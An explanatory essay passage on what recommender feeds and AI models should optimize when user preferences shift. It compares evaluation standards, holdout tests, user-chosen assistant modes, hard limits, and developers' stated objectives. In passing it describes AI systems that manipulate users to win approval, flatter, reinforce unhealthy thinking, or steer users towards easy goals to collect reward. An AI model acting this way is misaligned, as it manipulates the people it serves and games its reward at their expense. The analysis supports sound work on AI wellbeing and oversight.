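| Whose evaluation counts | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The AI turns her into someone easier to please |
| The user at the end | The AI can use any means to win her over before she judges |
| The user at the start | The AI holds her to preferences she might have outgrown |
| The user as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her become wiser than that, and may still influence her badly |
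| The user at each moment, if her preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Often the AI may do nothing |
| The user's next reaction only | Clickbait and flattery still work, and the AI can't plan |
| One version of the user that the developer considers correct | The developer has to choose, and the AI may still push her away from that version |
| Every version of the user | Often the AI may do nothing |

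Current methods resemble several of these. Feeds that learn from clicks over time mostly use the user's preferences at each moment, and chatbots trained on ratings given after an answer come close to using her preferences at the end. Fixing her preferences at the start can do harm, though it sounds safer. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns its client's preferences while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them. They also describe Derek, who longs to be a poet. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, even after he came to hate it.

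The last rule in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows the AI to influence a user only if, for every state of mind θ that she could reach:

value of having the AI, judged by θ ≥ value of the AI doing nothing, judged by θ

Teaching someone a language she wants to learn would probably satisfy the rule, since neither the beginner nor the fluent speaker is likely to regret it. Showing Bob conspiracy theories violates it, because Bob as he is now objects. But for almost any serious decision, some possible version of the user would object, so applying the rule strictly would exclude much useful advice. Nobody can list all the people a user might become, either. The rule is more practical as a question for reviewers to ask about a particular feature than as a quantity for a system to maximize.

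### Designs that combine measures

A developer can use different measures for different purposes, so that the weaknesses of one matter less. In the simplest arrangement, the system learns every day from behaviour such as clicks, ratings and completed tasks, and wellbeing surveys serve as a check. Meanwhile, a randomly chosen holdout group keeps an older version or goes without the product for months. The developer surveys both groups and withdraws the new version if its users report lower wellbeing than the holdout group.

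A holdout is expensive and takes time. It needs thousands of people to detect a small effect, and it delays improvements for the people in it. Some of them will also switch to a competitor's product, which blurs the comparison. If the company often uses survey results to choose between versions, it gradually starts optimizing for the survey, which was meant to be a check. Suppose it tries twenty versions that are all equally good for users and surveys 17,400 people on each. By luck alone, the best would appear about 0.014 SD better than average, nearly half the smallest effect that a test of this size can reliably detect (0.03 SD). Testing the winner again on new people removes this error, but staff still have an incentive to favour changes that improve survey answers, so the company should keep some questions hidden from all product teams.

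A holdout also fails to detect slow changes if it ends too soon, and it misses any loss that falls on both groups, as in a collective trap.

Another design lets users set the goal. *Position* argues that every provider should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and she could overrule it. The developer would judge the mode by later outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards her goals.

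This design gives the developer a target that the user has stated, and it makes it legitimate for the assistant to disagree with her, since she asked for a coach. It also requires effort from her, and few people change their settings. People may resent a coach just when they need one and switch back to the concierge, and heavy-handed guidance can provoke them into doing the opposite. The assistant could also steer users' choice of goals. If it were rewarded when users achieved their goals, it would do best with users who set easy ones, so it would learn to suggest easy goals. A developer could record the goals in a neutral menu that the trained assistant can't influence, and ask about them again every few months so that they don't become a trap like Derek's. Even then, months of conversation with the assistant would affect what the user entered.

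Limits that no score can override address a different weakness, which is that enough engagement can outweigh any amount of harm. Suppose a feed maximizes engagement minus ten times some measure of harm. It would adopt a feature that adds 50 points of engagement and 4 points of harm, because the feature scores 50 − 40 = 10. A firm limit of 1 point of harm would rule out the feature however engaging it is. Ruan defends limits of this kind, arguing that a large gain in convenience or entertainment should not make up for the destruction of people's basic health or autonomy.

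OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains a version of this idea. Its highest-ranking rules, called root rules, apply no matter what users or companies building on the model ask for. They are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with serious crimes. OpenAI keeps them few because every hard rule also restricts legitimate uses. For instance, a limit on emotional manipulation could block a sad story or a motivational speech if the AI applied it crudely.

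Limits also cover only the harms that someone has thought of and can detect. A system trained to raise its score will tend to settle just inside them, where measurement errors matter most. A model also learns written rules through training, so it may follow them imperfectly. Ordinary software can enforce a limit more dependably, such as no notifications after 11 pm, but only when the requirement is simple.

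### What developers say they optimize

Feed companies are the most open about optimizing use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes live tests on the home feed of Pinterest, a site where people collect images and ideas. Rewarding recommendations that led people to download an image or take a screenshot raised weekly active users by 0.1%. In a month-long test of one configuration, unsuccessful sessions fell by 0.40% and total time spent rose by 0.35%, and the paper reports both as improvements. Another change improved the home feed's overall figures, but over a longer period its less central users became less active and less likely to return, a loss of engagement that the overall figures didn't show.

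Other feed companies add more signals. For example, X predicts blocks and reports, and Kuaishou asks users a one-tap satisfaction question. Both companies still rely mainly on what users do in the app, and neither optimizes for how users' lives are going.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user's wellbeing is engaging. It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. This comes close to making reflective preference the standard. The document describes the conduct Anthropic wants but doesn't list the signals Anthropic uses in training or their weights.

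OpenAI makes a more specific commitment. A root rule in its *Model Spec* forbids the assistant to pursue revenue or sales of paid plans as a goal of its own. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the rule also expresses the company's intention to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarize an August 2026 update to the *Model Spec*, which added guidance on how assistants should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. The summary mentions no change to the rule about objectives.

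The word "non-beneficial" does not specify who decides when an extra hour benefits the user. The rule also governs the assistant's answers more directly than it governs the company's choices. If two versions of ChatGPT both followed the rule, OpenAI could still release the one that brought more people back each day, since it treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not say how much weight it would give them relative to return visits.

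Outsiders can check some of this. In one *Model Spec* example, a user on the free plan who is short of money and needs only simple help asks about upgrading, and the assistant should say that the free plan may be enough. Anyone can ask ChatGPT the same question. OpenAI has also published a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to cover as much of the *Model Spec* as possible, and acknowledges that its released models don't yet follow the document fully. X's published code lets researchers see which predicted actions enter the ranking, although the code alone can't prove that X's servers run the same version.

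Behavioural tests can't establish what a company rewarded in training. OpenAI says that some of its commitments concern training intent and go beyond directly measurable behaviour. A model that recommends the free plan might still keep people talking longer than they need, and a tester who saw one conversation could not tell whether training had encouraged this. To check the promise about time-on-site, an auditor would need the training signals and their weights, along with records of launch decisions, including any in which OpenAI rejected a version that kept people on the site longer.
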